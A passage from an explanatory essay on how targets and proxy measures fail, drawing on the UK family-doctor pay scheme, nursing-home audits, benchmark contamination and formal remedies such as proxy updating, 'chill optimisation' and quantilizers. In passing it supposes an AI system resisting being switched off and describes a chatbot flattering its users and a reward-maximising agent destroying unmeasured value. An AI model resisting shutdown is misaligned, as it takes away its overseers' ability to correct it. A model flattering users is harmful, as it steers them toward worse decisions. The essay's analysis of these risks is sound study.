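A held-out measure also tends to become less useful over time. Citations served as a held-out measure for nursing homes until the government built them into its star ratings, and a public coding benchmark stops working once models have trained on its answers. OpenAI now favours tests in which experts write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers, though it admits that these take a lot of resources.

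Audits need to be secret because people may improve only while someone is watching, as American nursing homes did during inspections. Human judgement needs formal weight in decisions. OpenAI's testers could say what they thought, but they had no formal power to stop the release over their doubts.

The UK scheme for paying family doctors shows why the length of follow-up matters. After one year, the figures that Ho and colleagues reviewed showed a clear gain and no neglect. After three years, most of the gain had disappeared, and unrewarded routine checks, such as recording blood pressure, had fallen to 4.3 percentage points below trend.

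AI may make some of this easier. OpenAI says its models can now inspect tests and failed attempts in far more depth than was practical before. This supports the defenders, because the same progress that increases optimisation pressure also helps people check its results. But the AI-assisted review found fewer than half as many weak tests as the human reviewers did, so relying on AI alone would be risky.

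### Stopping the payments

In 2014 the UK scheme stopped paying for many of its targets. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) compares 12 of these targets with 6 that the scheme still paid for, using data from 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. Recorded care fell on all 12 in the first year without payment and hardly changed on the other 6.

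The fall was larger for care that doctors had to record by hand. Records of lifestyle advice for people with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points, though some doctors may have gone on giving the advice without recording it. Laboratory results go into a patient's record automatically. Thyroid tests for people with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points, and the share of heart patients with well-controlled cholesterol fell by 10.7. Those falls are hard to explain by missing records, which suggests that some patients did get less care.

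Withdrawing the payments therefore helped to separate good care from good records, which years of high scores had not done. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* supports the view that the payments caused the change. It examined weight checks for people with serious mental illness, where doctors lost the payment and later got it back. The researchers argue that coincidence is unlikely to explain the response to both the loss and the return of the payment.

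Ho and colleagues also compared the effects of starting and stopping payments on 14 matching sets of indicators. Care was 1.4 points above trend three years after payments began, and 3.9 points below trend three years after they stopped. Payment may have weakened doctors' own reasons for doing the work, as in the popular account of the day-care fine. Doctors may instead have stopped recording care they still gave. Or the original gain may have been larger than it looked, because the earlier trend could not have continued forever. The decline after payments stopped doesn't show which explanation is right.

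It also can't show that the payments harmed other work unless researchers track unrewarded care too. In the interview *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*, a member of Minchin's team suggested withdrawing payments from randomly chosen practices, which would provide a fair comparison.

In Tower Hamlets, in east London, 29 of 36 practices left the national scheme for a local one that promoted more holistic care. In *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024) compared the two groups using the national scheme's own scores. Those scores can measure any decline in the care that the old targets covered, but not most of what patients might have gained from the new approach.

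### Updating the proxy

The remedies in the formal models all depend on people being able to observe something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that a person check on the agent at regular intervals and either give it a new proxy or switch it off. Each new proxy should cover the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those where extra resources currently add the most value.

Neth's example shows how this works. Suppose there are 4 units of happiness and 1 of beauty, for a total of 5. More beauty is now much cheaper than more happiness, so the person tells the agent to maximise beauty. The agent spends the unused part of the budget and then starts to cut happiness:

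| Beauty | Happiness | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The result is best if the person steps in when the two goods are equal. If the person steps in too late, total value ends up lower than at the start. People therefore have to check often, or the agent has to work slowly enough for them to keep up.

The method also requires an agent that doesn't waste resources. A wasteful agent might destroy a huge amount of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness between one check and the next. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the safest choice against the worst possible wasteful agent is to switch it off immediately.

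Neth objects that the person must know how valuable a little more of each attribute would be, including attributes that nobody can measure. Anyone who knew that would hardly need a proxy. This objection is serious for the guarantee but less so for everyday use. A parent who can't measure musical education can still tell that a school teaches almost no music, and that may be enough to choose a better target for next year.

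### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own suggestion, which he calls chill optimisation, demands less. People pursue the best proxy they can find, stop if true value starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-4o.

The rule works well if people notice the loss quickly. In Neth's example with 3 units of each good at the start, stopping at the peak gives nearly the best possible result. An observer who notices only after losing one unit of beauty ends up no better off than at the start, and one who notices after losing two units ends up worse off.

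Neth acknowledges that the effects may be delayed and that people may not know what caused them. A school might abandon a good reading target because a budget cut made everything worse, or keep a bad one because richer families moved into the area. Laws and institutions can also require people to keep a failing target, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

The rule also fails when things keep improving, but by less than expected. In the UK scheme, cholesterol testing of patients with arterial disease kept rising but fell below its earlier trend, so someone waiting for things to get worse would never have stopped. To notice such a loss, people have to know what would have happened without the target, which is much harder than seeing whether things have improved.

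### Optimising less hard

Cross and colleagues favour quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer might, for example, pick at random from the top tenth of its options. This approach doesn't require people to notice a loss afterwards.

The earlier example, in which one job applicant in a thousand has a fake qualification worth 100 points, shows the advantage. An employer who hires the top scorer from 10,000 applicants will almost certainly hire someone with a fake qualification. If the employer instead picks at random from the top 1,000, the chance of that is only 1%, and the average recruit is still about 1.7 standard deviations better than the average applicant.

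This employer needs to know that fakes are rare among ordinary applicants, but doesn't need to be able to spot one. If a tenth of all applicants were fakes, they would fill the top tenth. The small risk in each hire also adds up, and an employer who makes 100 such hires has about a 63% chance of hiring at least one fake.

Quantilizers protect much better against rare disasters than against ordinary neglect. If nearly every timetable that raises reading scores does so by cutting music, a school that picks one at random from the top tenth will still cut music. A firm that chooses to optimise less may also lose business to competitors, unless they have to follow the same rule.

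### Losses that nobody has found

Every known case of a corrected measure is one where someone found the problem, so these cases, however many there are, can't show how many problems remain hidden. They also make discovery look faster than it is. For example, someone writing in 2026 can know about a problem that began in 2020 only if it was found within six years.

Failures can also seem more common than they are, because researchers look for harm where they already suspect it and newspapers have little reason to report that a hospital target worked as planned. We therefore can't tell from the known failures how often measures fail.

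People can sometimes estimate how much they have missed. Suppose two inspectors independently check the same records. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 50, with 20 on both lists. The second inspector found half of the first one's errors, so probably found about half of all errors, which suggests a total of about 100. Together they found 70, so about 30 remain. But if both inspectors tend to overlook the same things, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

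A random sample avoids some of this. OpenAI could have asked its engineers to review a random 50 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that its filter had passed, to see how many were broken. A government could likewise choose 20 of its old targets at random and study the effects of each, whether or not anyone had complained. That would show much better than any collection of scandals how often targets do unnoticed harm.

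### When correction fails

Slow harm is difficult to correct because the damage may be done before anyone suspects it. The foresters in Scott's account could not simply put back the soil that the first spruce crop had used up. OpenAI, by contrast, could restore an old model within a day because it had kept a copy.

Harm can also go unnoticed when each victim loses only a little or doesn't know what they have lost. A patient whose name disappears from a waiting list may assume it was a mistake. ChatGPT's users could compare their strangest conversations in public, but someone who gets slightly too much encouragement from a chatbot has nothing striking to post.

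Correction is least likely when the people who judge the results rely on the same measure as the people who produce them. OpenAI's A/B test had this weakness. Surrogation, in which managers mistake their measure for the goal, can create the same weakness even where a better measure exists, because those managers see no reason to check anything else.

A mildly flattering chatbot could combine all these problems. Its users might make slightly worse decisions for years and still rate it highly. A company could test for this by giving a random group of users a less agreeable version for a year, then comparing how the two groups' decisions turned out, such as whether the businesses they started were still open. The company would have to be willing to act on the result even if users preferred the flattering version.
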